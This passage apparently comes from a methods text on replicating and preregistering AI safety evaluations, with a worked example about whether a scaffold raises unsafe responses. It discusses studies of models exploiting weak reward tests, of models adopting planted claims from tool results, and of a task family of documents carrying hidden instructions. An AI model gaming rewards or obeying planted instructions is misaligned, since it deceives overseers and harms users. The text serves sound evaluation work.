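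The same arithmetic gives a *prediction interval for the repeat*. If both studies have a standard error of 4 and the true contrast is unchanged, the repeat should fall within 12 ± 1.96 × 5.7, or about 0.9 to 23.1. The evaluator can publish this range before anyone runs the repeat. For a new family or model, the true contrast may differ, so the evaluator has to add τ² under the square root, as in the earlier interval for a ninth family.

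Both rules are lenient when the original study is imprecise. If the standard error had been 6 in each study, the original would barely have reached significance, and the prediction interval would run from about −5 to 29. A repeat that found no contrast at all would then count as consistent with the original.

Uri Simonsohn's 2015 *small telescopes* rule deals with this problem. If an astronomer reports a planet and a larger telescope doesn't show it, there may still be a planet, but one too faint for the first telescope to have seen. Simonsohn proposed calculating the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting, which is about 1.52 times that study's standard error, or 6.1 points here. The repeat fails if it shows, at the 5% level, that the true effect is smaller than this threshold. He recommended giving the repeat 2.5 times as many observations as the original, so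 that it would fail about 80% of the time if the true effect were zero.

Finally, the second team can run an *equivalence test around zero* to check whether the contrast is too small to matter. The next table applies each rule to both repeats, with a 5-point margin for the equivalence test.

| Rule | Repeat of 3, standard error 4 | Repeat of 3, standard error 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant again | No | Yes |
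| Test of the difference | 1.6 standard errors: no clear conflict | 2.2 standard errors: conflict |
| Prediction interval | 0.9 to 23.1: inside | 3.9 to 20.1: outside |
| Small telescopes | Upper limit 9.6, above 6.1: no failure | Upper limit 4.6, below 6.1: failure |
| Equivalence to zero | −3.6 to 9.6: not shown | 1.4 to 4.6: shown |

The significance rule gives the wrong answer in both columns. The less precise repeat is inconclusive, while the more precise one shows that the contrast is smaller than reported and too small to matter.

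The rule for deciding whether a repeat failed should follow from the claim. Testing the difference between the original and repeat results suits a claim that the contrast is about the same size everywhere. If the claim is only that the contrast has the same sign everywhere, a repeat that finds a contrast of 3 points in the original direction, with a standard error of 1, supports it.

The developer claims that the scaffold makes no meaningful difference, so the original result in each ordinary family is a pass on an equivalence test. A repeat contradicts that result only if it finds a confirmed exceedance. Requiring every family to pass again would be too strict, because even if the contrasts measured in the seven ordinary families were exactly right, a repeat of the same size would pass all seven only about a third of the time.

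These calculations treat the original and the repeat as independent, which is wrong for a same-item repeat. Part of each standard error comes from the choice of items, and that part cancels when both runs use the same ones. If it accounts for half of each squared standard error, the difference between 12 and 3 has a standard error of 4 instead of 5.7. The results are then 2.25 standard errors apart and do conflict. A drop from 12 to 3 is therefore harder to attribute to ordinary variation if the second team reused the original items than if it wrote new ones.

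### New items in the same family

Changing the items matters most when a claim depends on a small difference. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored models on five benchmarks using half the items in each. They kept the items that least favoured any one line of models, such as Qwen or Llama, after allowing for the models' general ability. For comparison, they drew random halves with the same mix of topics and difficulty.

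The overall rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95, but many pairs of models from different lines that had been within 1 point of each other swapped places. In four benchmarks, 31% to 47% of these pairs reversed in the halves Zheng and Yang selected, compared with 11% to 25% in a typical random half. In the fifth, WinoGrande, about 34% reversed in both kinds of half. The random halves are the better guide to an ordinary repeat, because Zheng and Yang selected the others for a property that can affect the comparison. Even a random half shares all its items with the full benchmark, so new items would probably reverse more pairs. A ranking claim about two models less than a point apart therefore needs evidence from new items.

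Other contrasts hold up very well when the materials change. The Psychonomic Society's *Nine bets on replicability that you will win everywhere* describes a 2017 study in which Rolf Zwaan and colleagues had people do nine standard cognitive tasks twice. The effects were about as large the second time, whether the materials were the same or new. The researchers had chosen tasks known to be robust. They attributed the stability to how tightly such tasks constrain behaviour, but open-ended prompts constrain a model much less.

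New items also guard against a language model recognising the test. Evaluators sometimes borrow famous psychology experiments, such as Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which people often repeated a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. A model was probably trained on many accounts of this experiment. If it goes along with the group, it may be yielding to pressure or reproducing the result it associates with the experiment.

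An evaluator can test whether conformity extends beyond the textbook experiment by writing a disguised version with the same structure but invented content, such as matching strings of made-up symbols instead of lines. Suppose the group's wrong answer raises the error rate by 40 points in the textbook version and by 2 in the disguised one. If both estimates are precise, they refute the claim that the model conforms in general and support only a claim about the textbook version. The evaluator should also vary whether the prompt names the experiment, because naming it can trigger the expected behaviour even when the content is new.

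A disguised version can mislead if it is harder. A model that gets 12% of the symbol questions wrong with a group present and 10% wrong when alone has a conformity effect of 2 points, not 12. If the effect is *larger* in disguise, the model may still have recognised the structure, though it isn't simply repeating the published figure. Several disguised scenarios are better than one, because a single scenario may have peculiarities unrelated to the disguise.

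### The same model on another day

Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested whether Claude Opus 5 is more likely to adopt an unsupported claim when a tool returns it. The model had to name an item's colour code or abstain, and one message in the conversation gave a wrong code. In the first run, the model adopted the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when it came from a tool result, and in none of the 22 usable trials when it came from an earlier statement by the assistant.

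Bronder then registered a rule for a repeat and ran the repeat four days later with newly generated requests. The model adopted the code in 7 of 24 trials with the tool result and none of 24 with the assistant's statement (*p* = 0.0047), which met the rule. The difference was in the same direction as in the original but half the size, 29 percentage points instead of 58.

The repeat supports a claim about the sign of the difference, but it isn't clear whether the size really changed. Bronder compared the two tool-result rates in two ways, both chosen after seeing the data, and got *p*-values of 0.080 and 0.021. The fall came entirely from two of the three colour codes, with only eight trials per colour in each run. The cause could be chance, the new item names or a change on the provider's side, which can't be ruled out because no version identifier beyond the model's name was available.

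A third study changed the comparison by having the user's message announce two records in advance, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text. Only one of them gave a code for the item in question. Claude adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the text. The registered prediction that the tool result would have more influence failed.

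This result counts against the general claim that tool results carry more authority than text, but it isn't a failed replication of the first contrast, because Bronder replaced the comparison condition and changed the instructions. The assistant's statement had produced no more wrong codes than having no claim, so the first two studies compared tool results with a form of text that had no detectable influence. The third has the opposite problem, since a score of 60 out of 60 left no room for tool results to score higher. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, in this task, a tool result has more influence than an earlier statement by the assistant.

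Chance is a less likely explanation for the drift in Wu and Xiao's simulated societies, where the rate of giving to an unknown partner rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93. If each rate came from 24 decisions, the study's usual number, the rise is about 2.9 standard errors. Wu and Xiao therefore report every such rate with a date as well as a model name.

Wu and Xiao also reran their main tests as a confirmation. The contrasts held, but the baseline rate fell short of the threshold they had set. The supplementary tables show that the early tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the rerun used Claude Sonnet 5, although they call both the primary engine. Because the model changed, the missed threshold doesn't show that the original baseline was wrong for Sonnet 4.6, but it does limit the claim about the baseline to that version.

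The verdict "supported" fits the claim that a bad report about a partner reduces giving, for both versions, but not a claim about how much it reduces giving. On Sonnet 4.6, a bad report cut the giving rate from 100% to zero. If the rate with a report is zero, the reduction equals the baseline rate, so a baseline that moves from 60% to 93% also moves the reduction by 33 points. Wu and Xiao logged their predictions internally, without independent registration. This makes the failed threshold more convincing than the successes, since researchers have little reason to invent a failure.

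### New models

Wu and Xiao gave the same bad report to six model configurations. Giving fell by 50 to 100 percentage points in five of them. In the sixth, DeepSeek V4 Flash with reasoning off, it stayed at 100%, although the same weights with reasoning on went from 92% to zero. The sixth configuration could respond to reports, since its giving fell to 25% when the prompt said that three participants had complained. This refutes the claim that a bad report has a similar effect in every model, and shows that changing a setting can matter as much as changing the model.

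In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) planned a repeat across models in more detail. Developers often train models to write code by rewarding programs that pass a set of tests. Weak tests accept some wrong programs, and they accept the same ones every time. Zhang trained one copy of a small Qwen model on 250 tasks with the original weak tests, and another copy on the same tasks with a much larger set of extra tests. Before training, Zhang audited sample programs to estimate how often the weak tests would accept a program that the extra tests rejected.

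Before collecting data on a DeepSeek model and a Llama model, Zhang fixed three criteria and specified that the DeepSeek results would decide the outcome. First, at least 10% of the wrongly rewarded programs had to contain real errors, rather than fail only because the extra tests were faulty. Second, wrong rewards had to occur mainly on the tasks where the audit predicted them. Third, wrongly rewarded programs had to make up a larger share of rewards on tasks the audit had flagged than on the other tasks.

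| Result | Qwen (original) | DeepSeek (deciding) | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rewarded programs with real errors | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Correlation between audit and wrong rewards | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Flagged minus other tasks, share of wrong rewards (points) | +43.8 | +45.6 | +34.4 |
| Advantage of strict tests on flagged new tasks (points) | +1.60 | −1.39 | Positive, not significant |

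DeepSeek met all three criteria, and Llama showed the same pattern. Because Zhang named the deciding model beforehand, he or she could not stress whichever of the two came out better. The 10% threshold is lax, however, because a share of 11% would have counted as replicating 47.6%, though a test of the difference might well have found a conflict. Zhang therefore says only that the share is large in all three models, not that it is the same.

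The result in the bottom row of the table, which was not one of the criteria, did not transfer. On new tasks that the audit had flagged, the Qwen model trained with strict tests did better than the one trained with weak tests, while the reverse was true for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's reversal is uncertain on its own, because its 90% interval only just excludes zero and an exact test gives *p* = 0.094. But the two models' results are 3.0 points apart, which is more than 3 standard errors across training runs. This casts doubt on the claim that weak tests do this kind of damage in every model. The claim is fragile even for Qwen, since five tasks account for 60% of the gap and the interval includes zero without them.

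Zhang also compared how much each task favoured one kind of training over the other. These effects had a correlation of −0.216 between DeepSeek and Llama, so a task that showed damage in one model did not tend to show it in the other. Zhang warns that the correlation tells us little because the effects are close to zero. If only a tenth of the variation in each model's task effects were real and the rest noise, even perfect agreement between the real effects would produce a correlation of only 0.1. The result therefore does not support a claim about particular tasks, but it is only weak evidence against one.

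### Repeats that are too small

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied how scores change when an evaluator replaces a judge model with a newer version. They tested whether the two versions would agree more closely about a flawed research proposal if both received a short note describing its defect. In an exploratory analysis, a genuine note closed the gap by 0.214 standard deviations more than a mismatched note, with a 95% interval of 0.059 to 0.368. They then registered a repeat with two versions of a Mistral judge and 33 flawed proposals. In the repeat, the difference between the notes' effects was −0.082, with an interval of −0.493 to +0.329.

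Zhang and Yang say that the effect failed to replicate, but the repeat was too imprecise to contradict the original. The two results differ by 0.296, which is only 1.3 standard errors. The 90% interval for the repeat runs from −0.427 to +0.263, so an equivalence test excludes only effects beyond 0.427 standard deviations, twice the size of the original. If the original estimate was exactly right and also applied to Mistral, a repeat of this size would have detected the effect about 27% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required roughly 200 proposals. The repeat therefore leaves the claim about Mistral untested and doesn't show that the effect is limited to the other judges.

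This repeat could also have been uninformative because the newer Mistral version gave the same score to 93% of the 300 proposals in a larger pool, and a judge that always gives the same score can't respond to a note. Zhang and Yang checked for this and found that the scores in the repeat still varied.

In the reward study, Zhang reports power alongside a null result, which makes the result much easier to interpret. Zhang tested whether training for 800 steps instead of 400 would increase the share of cases in which the only rewarded programs were wrong, and found no increase in DeepSeek or Llama. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps in DeepSeek, but only a 37% chance of detecting a rise of about four points over the whole run in Llama. Growth of that size is therefore unlikely in DeepSeek but remains possible in Llama. Both models used the same 250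 tasks as before, so the results don't cover new tasks.

### Three verdicts on a failed repeat

Suppose the developer's original result in an ordinary family was −1 point, well inside the 5-point margin. A second team then runs new items from that family, with a standard error of 1.5 points.

- **The claim is rejected** if the second team used the model and conditions that the claim names and found a confirmed exceedance. A result of +9 would do, because its 95% interval runs from about 6 to 12.
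- **The claim is limited to a model version** if the second team got the +9 with a newer version and the old version still gives a result inside the margin.
- **The repeat shows only low power** if its interval includes values on both sides of the margin. A result of +4 would be inconclusive in this way. The family's earlier pass still stands, though people should hold it with less confidence.

The old version should also be run on the second test. If only the new version was, the original result might have been a fluke, in which case the claim was never true of any version. The best design runs both versions on the same new items at the same time and tests the difference between their contrasts.

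If a claim covers future versions, a confirmed exceedance in any of them is enough to reject it. Developers make such claims, perhaps unintentionally, when they write that "the scaffold is safe" without naming a model.

### When the original model is gone

Evaluators often can't repeat a study exactly, because providers retire hosted models and may change them without changing the name. If a model's weights are public, an evaluator can record a hash of the file, which can be checked later to see whether the file has changed. Zhang and Yang recorded hashes for their main comparisons, and they note that even a dated snapshot of a hosted model doesn't guarantee that the model is unchanged.

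Blaming a failed repeat on a silent update to a hosted model requires independent evidence, as does any other excuse for a failed test. Otherwise no repeat could count against a claim about a hosted model, since an update could explain any bad result. One way to get this evidence is to run a fixed set of control prompts, unrelated to the claim, with every study. With 150 responses on each date, a shift from 60% to 75% would be detected about 80% of the time. If the control prompts give the same results as before, the excuse is weaker, although an update could still have affected only the behaviour in question.

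Evaluators can also reduce the effect of drift on the contrast by alternating the two conditions on the same day. Drift that moves both rates equally then cancels out, but drift won't cancel out if one rate is stuck at zero, as in the giving experiment.

The judge may have changed as well. When Zhang and Yang replaced one Qwen judge with its successor, 37% of the top-rated proposals changed, 12 percentage points more than changed between runs of a single version. A second team using an updated judge could easily mistake the effect of the new judge for a change in the model under test. If the first team has kept its model's responses, the second can score both sets with the same judge.

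Sometimes the original model is no longer available, and a failed repeat on its successor can't show whether the first result was wrong. That question matters less once nobody can deploy the original model. A developer who wants to use the successor needs evidence about the successor, and the failed repeat provides it.

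## Registered plans: writing the conditions down in advance

An evaluator testing a stability claim has to choose the families, margins, formats, scoring rules and sample sizes, and decide what would count as a failed repeat. Most of these choices have several defensible options. An evaluator who makes them after seeing the results can often find a combination that supports the claim, perhaps without realising it. The usual remedy is *preregistration*, in which the evaluator publishes a dated record of the hypotheses, analyses and decision rules before collecting data. Readers can then compare this record with the final report.

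The developer in the running example could have registered the following plan before the first run. The product and its costs are invented, as are the eight contrasts.

### A plan for the running example

The plan opens with the sentence the developer hopes to publish: with model version 3 at its default settings, adding scaffold version 2 changes the rate of unsafe responses to English prompts by less than 5 percentage points in families 1 to 7, and by less than 2 points in family 8. The claim does not cover other languages, later versions or unlisted families. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) includes a similar register of claims for a planned study of whether models can tell a real instruction from a quoted one. Each entry also includes what would make the claim fail and when to withdraw it.

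The product is an office assistant, and the families come from what it can do.

| Family | Reason for including it | Break-even rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sales dialogues | The most common use | 8 |
| 2. Bias questions | Customers use it to compare job applicants | 6 |
| 3. Common false beliefs | Users act on its factual answers | 7 |
| 4. Users who have stated an opinion | Managers ask it to check their plans | 8 |
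| 5. Requests for personal data | It can search staff records | 5 |
| 6. Documents with hidden instructions | It reads incoming email | 5 |
| 7. Purchases that need approval | It can place orders | 6 |
| 8. Requests for help with a cyberattack | It can run code and reach other computers | See below |

The developer proposes family 8 as safety-critical. Before registration, two outside security specialists review the list. They may add families, mark others as safety-critical or tighten margins, but may not do the reverse. The plan also lists the families the developer considered and left out, so readers can see the gaps.

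The scale is percentage points, because the margins concern the number of unsafe responses. The developer will also report log-odds but will not base any verdict on them.

For an ordinary family, the margin comes from the point at which the scaffold stops being worth using:

break-even rise = monthly benefit of the scaffold / (monthly requests × cost of one unsafe response).

In family 7, for example, the scaffold saves $3,000 a month on 10,000 purchase requests, and undoing an unauthorised purchase costs $5 on average. The break-even rise is 3,000/(10,000 × 5), or 6 percentage points. The developer uses the lowest of the seven figures, 5 points, for all the ordinary families.

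Nobody can put a credible price on help with a cyberattack, so the margin for family 8 is based on how many more answers staff can review. Staff check suspicious answers in this family before users see them, and they could handle 200 more a month. The family receives 10,000 requests a month, so the margin is 2 percentage points. Some readers may well think this too generous, but stating the reason lets them dispute it as well as the number.

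The developer runs a pilot without the scaffold to check that the baseline rate is between 6% and 89% in each ordinary family and between 2% and 96% in family 8. As a positive control, the developer also tells the model to be less cautious, which must produce a detectable rise in every family. The sample sizes below assume a baseline of 10%. At a baseline of 20%, a harmless scaffold would pass in family 8 only about 80% of the time with the planned sample, instead of 98%. If the pilot shows a baseline above 10%, the developer may increase the sample sizes, since this decision doesn't depend on the contrast.

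All families use open answers. Family 8 also has a second format, in which the model can make a tool call, because a model can refuse in words and still act. For the same reason, *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), a study of harmful tool use, counts a harmful call as a violation even if the accompanying text refuses. The developer uses the same rule, and the claim about family 8 covers both formats.

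### A threshold for the scorer

A judge model scores the responses, and the plan must specify how accurate the judge has to be. A single figure for agreement with human labels is a poor requirement. Reynolds labelled 54 model outputs in a pilot and found that 46 complied with the stated policy. A judge that called every output compliant would have passed an 85% threshold by agreeing with him on 85.2% of outputs, yet it would have missed all seven violations. The first judge he tested agreed with him on 88.9% of outputs and caught three of the seven violations. On a different question, whether the model had completed its task, the judge with the highest agreement never used the label "partial success", although it was the correct label for 11 outputs.

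The developer therefore sets a separate limit for each kind of error and checks both limits with and without the scaffold. The judge may miss at most 10% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag at most 2% of safe ones. Estimating the miss rate takes many labels because unsafe responses are rare. A random sample of 1,000 responses would contain about 100 unsafe ones, and if the judge missed 10 of those, its true miss rate could still be from 6% to 17%.

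Errors within these limits would still shrink a true contrast of 5 points to 4.4, so the developer divides the measured contrast and its standard error by 0.88 before comparing them with the margin. In family 8, where the margin is tighter, people check every response that the judge flags. This removes false alarms, so the developer corrects only for unsafe responses that the judge missed. People also label 1,000 unflagged responses from each condition, in case the judge misses more in one than in the other. With about 1% of these responses unsafe, that sample would usually reveal only an imbalance of at least 1.2 points.

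If the judge doesn't meet its validation thresholds, the developer may repair it on one set of responses and validate it again on another, or have people score all the responses. If the developer does neither, the task family counts as untested. Lowering the thresholds to match the judge's results would make the validation pointless.

### Sample sizes and rules for errors

The plan sets the sample sizes from the margins because the first run's standard error of 1.5 points was too large for family 8. Even an estimate of zero would have had a 90% interval of −2.5 to +2.5 points. The plan has nine equivalence tests, one for each ordinary family and two for family 8. A harmless scaffold needs a 97.6% chance of passing each test to have an 80% chance of passing all nine. With a perfect scorer, this would take about 1,100 responses per condition in an ordinary family and 6,800 in each format of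 family 8. Allowing for the judge's permitted errors raises these numbers to 1,500 and 7,700, with standard errors of about 1.3 and 0.5 points. The study needs 51,800 responses in total.

Writing 7,700 different requests for help with a cyberattack may be too expensive. A 3-point margin would need only 3,400 requests, but the developer would have to explain how staff could handle 300 more suspicious answers a month.

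Each equivalence test runs at 5% without correction, because all nine have to pass. One confirmed exceedance is enough to reject the claim, so each exceedance test runs at 5%/9, or 0.56%. The developer confirms an exceedance when an interval of 2.54 standard errors on either side of the estimate lies entirely beyond the margin. In family 8, an estimated rise of up to about 1.2 points passes, one above 3.3 is a confirmed exceedance, and anything between is inconclusive. The correction therefore affects only whether the developer writes "rejected" or "inconclusive", and the developer can't publish the claim in either case.

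Under the replication rule, a second team runs new items in the same families with the same sample sizes. The replication fails only if that team finds a confirmed exceedance.

Before registering the plan, the developer should run the analysis on simulated data. Reynolds did this to check that his decision rules could distinguish between faulty items, faulty judge prompts and claims that were too broad. Simulating a scaffold with no effect would have shown the developer that a pass in family 8 was impossible with 800 responses.

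### Excuses and missing results

The plan allows a result to be set aside only for a scoring error, a faulty test item, or an outage at the model's provider. Each needs evidence other than the result itself, and the developer has to check for the same fault in every family and both conditions.

One item in Reynolds's pilot shows how to handle a suspected fault. It gave two conflicting colour instructions and told the model to follow "the previous instruction". The expected response was to point out the ambiguity, but two models answered blue and the third answered green. The item may be at fault, since both readings seem possible. Reynolds did not change the expected answer, because he had already seen the outputs. He referred the item to reviewers who will judge it without seeing them.

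A registered plan also needs a rule for missing results. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, compared software agents that plan before writing code with agents that start directly. Their protocol for one set of experiments required valid outcomes from all 1,200 runs, but they got 1,199. In the remaining run, the agent kept requesting a search tool that the planning stage didn't allow. Before looking at the results for each condition, they decided to calculate everything twice, counting the missing run first as a failure and then as a success. Letting the planner see the task raised the success rate by 16.25 percentage points in the first calculation and 16.67 in the second.

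Because the protocol had failed, the researchers downgraded all 1,200 runs to supporting evidence, including a complete set of 480 runs at a higher computing budget in which planning with the task visible beat direct work by 29.6 points. They were right to follow their rule, but the rule was needlessly strict, because one outcome out of 240 in a condition can change the contrast by at most 0.4 points.

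The developer's rule for missing responses should depend on how far they could move the contrast. In family 8, if 1% of the responses in each condition were missing, the contrast could fall anywhere in a 2-point range, which is as wide as the margin. If eight of 7,700 were missing in each condition, the range would be only 0.2 points. The plan therefore accepts missing responses if the verdict is the same at both ends of the range. Refusals and answers cut off by a length limit count as responses. Crashes caused by the scaffold also count, because they are part of what the scaffold does.

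The final report lists every departure from the plan, with its date, its reason, whether the developer had seen any contrasts by then, and the result without the departure.

### From results to verdicts

| Result | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Every family and format passes | Supported within its scope |
| Confirmed exceedance in family 8 | Rejected |
| Confirmed exceedance in an ordinary family | Rejected |
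| Interval crosses a margin | Inconclusive |
| Baseline outside its limits, or no response to the positive control | Family untested and removed from the scope |
| Scorer fails validation | Family untested and removed from the scope |
| Verdict changes with the format | Rejected if the claim covers every format and one shows a confirmed exceedance; otherwise narrowed to the formats that passed |
| Informative failed replication, same versions | Rejected |
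| Informative failed replication on a newer version, while the old version still passes | Limited to the old version |

Removing a saturated family narrows the claim after the study has begun, but the decision rests on the baseline and the positive control, neither of which depends on the contrast. This differs from narrowing a claim after seeing the outcome, which Reynolds says creates a new claim. Removal could still leave a developer with a claim that sounds general but omits the most dangerous family, so the plan adds that the developer makes no claim about safety across families if family 8 is untested.

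Two conditions can occur together, so the plan fixes an order. The developer first checks whether the measurement is valid, because a faulty scorer can create an exceedance as easily as hide one. Next come confirmed exceedances, then untested families, then inconclusive ones. For example:

- **An exceedance in family 8 and a saturated family 3.** The claim is rejected, since one counterexample is enough. Family 3 remains untested, and the developer should not list it among the families that passed.
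- **A baseline of 0% in family 8 that rises to 9% with the scaffold.** The baseline is outside its limits, but the exceedance counts. A floor can hide a rise but not create one.
- **An exceedance in family 8 according to a judge that failed validation.** The family is untested until people have scored the responses. If their labels also show an exceedance, the claim is rejected.
- **A pass with open answers in family 8 and an inconclusive result with tool calls.** The claim is inconclusive, because it covers both formats. The developer may still report the pass for open answers.
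- **A saturated family in which a second team, using harder items, finds an exceedance.** The original study never tested this family, so the second study is its first real test and not a failed replication. It contradicts any claim that includes such items.

After an inconclusive result, the developer will want to collect more data. Rerunning the test until it passes would raise the error rate above 5%, so a second run needs its own registered plan that includes the first run's data and accounts for the extra chance of passing.

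Under this plan, the corrected interval for family 8 in the first run is about 3.2 to 10.8 points, so the claim is rejected.

### Where margins and cutoffs come from

Published studies seldom give a reason like the developer's. The protocol of Zhang and colleagues set an equivalence margin of 10 points for comparing direct work with planning by agents that could see the task. They report that the archived materials contain no rationale for this margin based on deployment costs or statistical power. At the lower computing budget, the estimated loss was 10.0 or 9.6 points, depending on the missing run, and the equivalence test failed.

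That test had little chance of passing. The reported *p*-values imply a standard error of about 5.7 points, so the 90% interval extends 9.6 points on either side of the estimate. The interval would fit inside the margin only if the estimate were within half a point of zero. A power calculation beforehand would have shown this while there was still time to add tasks or drop the test.

In the study of speculative decoding, Kadadekar based the cutoff of 0.1 for Cohen's *h* on the same data it was meant to test. The cutoff is about four times the largest *h* among 17 comparisons of refusal rates, which was 0.024. Kadadekar calls this circularity a real weakness and tries to fix it by splitting the comparisons. Kadadekar used ten to set a new cutoff of 0.097, again four times their largest *h*. The other seven all had an *h* of zero and passed.

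This check is much weaker than it looks, because 16 of the 17 comparisons had an *h* of exactly zero. The one nonzero comparison was among the ten. If it had been among the seven, the cutoff would have been four times zero and the check would have failed. A random split would put it among the ten, and so pass the check, 59% of the time. The choice of comparisons also mattered. On jailbreak prompts, the largest *h* was 0.054, and four times that is 0.22.

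Splitting the data can work if both parts contain enough variation. Bonás and colleagues altered models' internal activity to change how often the models proposed harmful tool calls. They used 35 scenarios to build the intervention, 33 others to choose its settings and another 40 to test it, and kept related requests in the same set. But for one model, the 16 scenarios used to choose where to intervene produced only two unsafe responses, both from one group of related requests. Bonás and colleagues warn that this makes the choice less reliable.

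Even a perfect split can show only how large the differences usually are when nothing is wrong, not how large a difference has to be before it does harm, so it would not give the developer a safety margin. A conventional cutoff doesn't show when a difference becomes harmful either. For evaluators without separate data, Kadadekar recommends a cutoff of 0.2, which Cohen proposed as a general benchmark for small effects. That cutoff would allow a refusal rate to fall from 50% to just over 40%.

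### Thresholds or estimates

Reynolds raises a more fundamental objection to pass-fail thresholds. He had planned to measure how far a model's response changes when the source of an instruction has the authority to give it. Originally, at least three of the four sets of items in each tested combination had to show an effect whose whole 95% interval lay above 20 points, and the model had to respond correctly at least 90% of the time in each condition. He stopped using these requirements as pass-fail thresholds before collecting any study data.

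His main reason is that estimates that pass such a gate are too large on average. Suppose the true effect is 25 points and the standard error is 5. An estimate has to reach about 30 to pass, which happens 17% of the time, and the estimates that pass average 32. If the interval only had to lie above zero, nearly every estimate would pass and the average would be about 25. Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error.

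Reynolds also found a fault in how the rule allowed for irrelevant changes, such as rewording. The rule subtracted the largest of several measured shifts, which tends to be too large because the measurements are noisy. If four rewordings have no effect and each measurement has a standard error of 1.5 points, the largest of the four shifts will average about 2.2 points in size. Reynolds now subtracts an average shift.

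He keeps 20 points as the smallest effect worth acting on and 90% as a target precision, and uses both to decide how much data to collect. The 90% figure also helps him check whether the data are usable. He plans to replace the gate with a *multilevel estimate*, which covers the effect in all the families together and pulls the noisy individual results towards their common mean. Decisions will depend on this estimate, its uncertainty and a statement of how harmful each kind of error would be.

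His pilot shows why it helps to pull estimates toward each other. When he hid the expected answers from three judge models, one judge's agreement with his labels on policy compliance fell by 16.7 points. The multilevel model estimates a fall of 9.7 points for that judge, with an interval from a fall of 25.7 to a rise of 1.8. The smaller estimate is more believable because the 16.7-point fall was the largest of three noisy results.

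The developer's gate has the opposite bias, because it passes estimates close to zero. With the planned sample for an ordinary family, a scaffold that really adds 3 points would pass 46% of the time, and the passing estimates would average 1.9 points. Anyone who reads only about the families that passed will therefore think the scaffold is less harmful than it is.

Reynolds's argument is a good reason to publish every estimate, but not to abandon the gate. It shows that passing estimates are biased, not that the gate passes the wrong families too often. If a family's true contrast is at its margin, the equivalence test still passes it at most 5% of the time. A developer also has to decide whether to release the scaffold, so some threshold will apply, and an unwritten one is easy to move.

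Stating in advance how bad each error would be, as Reynolds proposes, would also prevent this. But the two approaches can lead to different decisions. Suppose the estimate in family 8 is 1.8 points with a standard error of 0.5. The gate blocks release, because the 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 2.6. If harm grows in proportion to the rise and the scaffold is worth using up to a rise of 2 points, the expected-loss calculation favours release. If a rise of 2.6 would be far worse than a rise of 1.8, the calculation may also favour blocking release. Whether the decisions differ therefore depends on how bad it would be to underestimate the rise. Where people can't agree on this, as with cyberattacks, a strict margin is easier to defend than a calculation with invented values.

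Pulling estimates together is also risky for a safety-critical family, which may differ in kind from the rest. Reynolds acknowledges that his eight families are not parallel kinds of thing, so the same doubt applies to his design. In the first run, the conclusion about family 8 would still hold, since its pooled estimate of 4.9 points has a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 7.4 if we treat the variation between families as known. The conclusion might not hold if the family had exceeded the threshold by less.

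The developer's plan can use both approaches. The gates decide whether the developer may publish the stability claim. The report gives the estimate and interval for every family, whether or not it passed, and adds a multilevel estimate for the seven ordinary families. That estimate excludes family 8 because the developer has already said it is different. If the developer wants to release a scaffold that failed a gate, the report must set out the expected benefits and harms and must not describe the scaffold as having passed.

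### What registration cannot fix

Registration makes it harder to hide a failure. Because Zaman and colleagues had set a 5% limit on buried messages in advance, Llama 3.3 70B's result was clearly a failed prediction. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary psychology articles with registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. This gap is too large to ignore, though some of it may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses.

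A plan has this effect only if someone compares it with the report. Also in 2021, Aline Claesen and colleagues checked 27 preregistered psychology studies and found that 25 departed from their plans. Only one of those 25 disclosed all its departures.

Model evaluations have a further weakness: a run may take only hours and cost little, so a developer can try ten versions of a study privately, register the one that worked and run it again. The public record would show nothing wrong. An independently dated registration does not prevent this, although it is better than the internal records Zhang and colleagues rely on. A stronger safeguard is for another organisation to write the final test items after registration and withhold them until the run. The developer could still have learned which task families to avoid, so outsiders should be able to add families to the list.

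Registration also doesn't make a bad rule good. The 10-point margin was in the protocol before the results, but it had no stated reason and almost no chance of producing a pass. Reynolds had registered his gates too, and he improved the plan by changing it. He could do so without suspicion because he had no data yet.

Fixing a task list in advance doesn't make the tasks representative. Zhang and colleagues froze their list of 40 software tasks before the main experiments, so they couldn't drop inconvenient ones. But 35 of the 40 come from a single project, Django. The researchers had screened 160 candidates, excluded the 90 that the agent never solved in three attempts, and taken the first 18 in alphabetical order from the 48 that it always solved. A result for these tasks may not hold for other projects or for harder problems.
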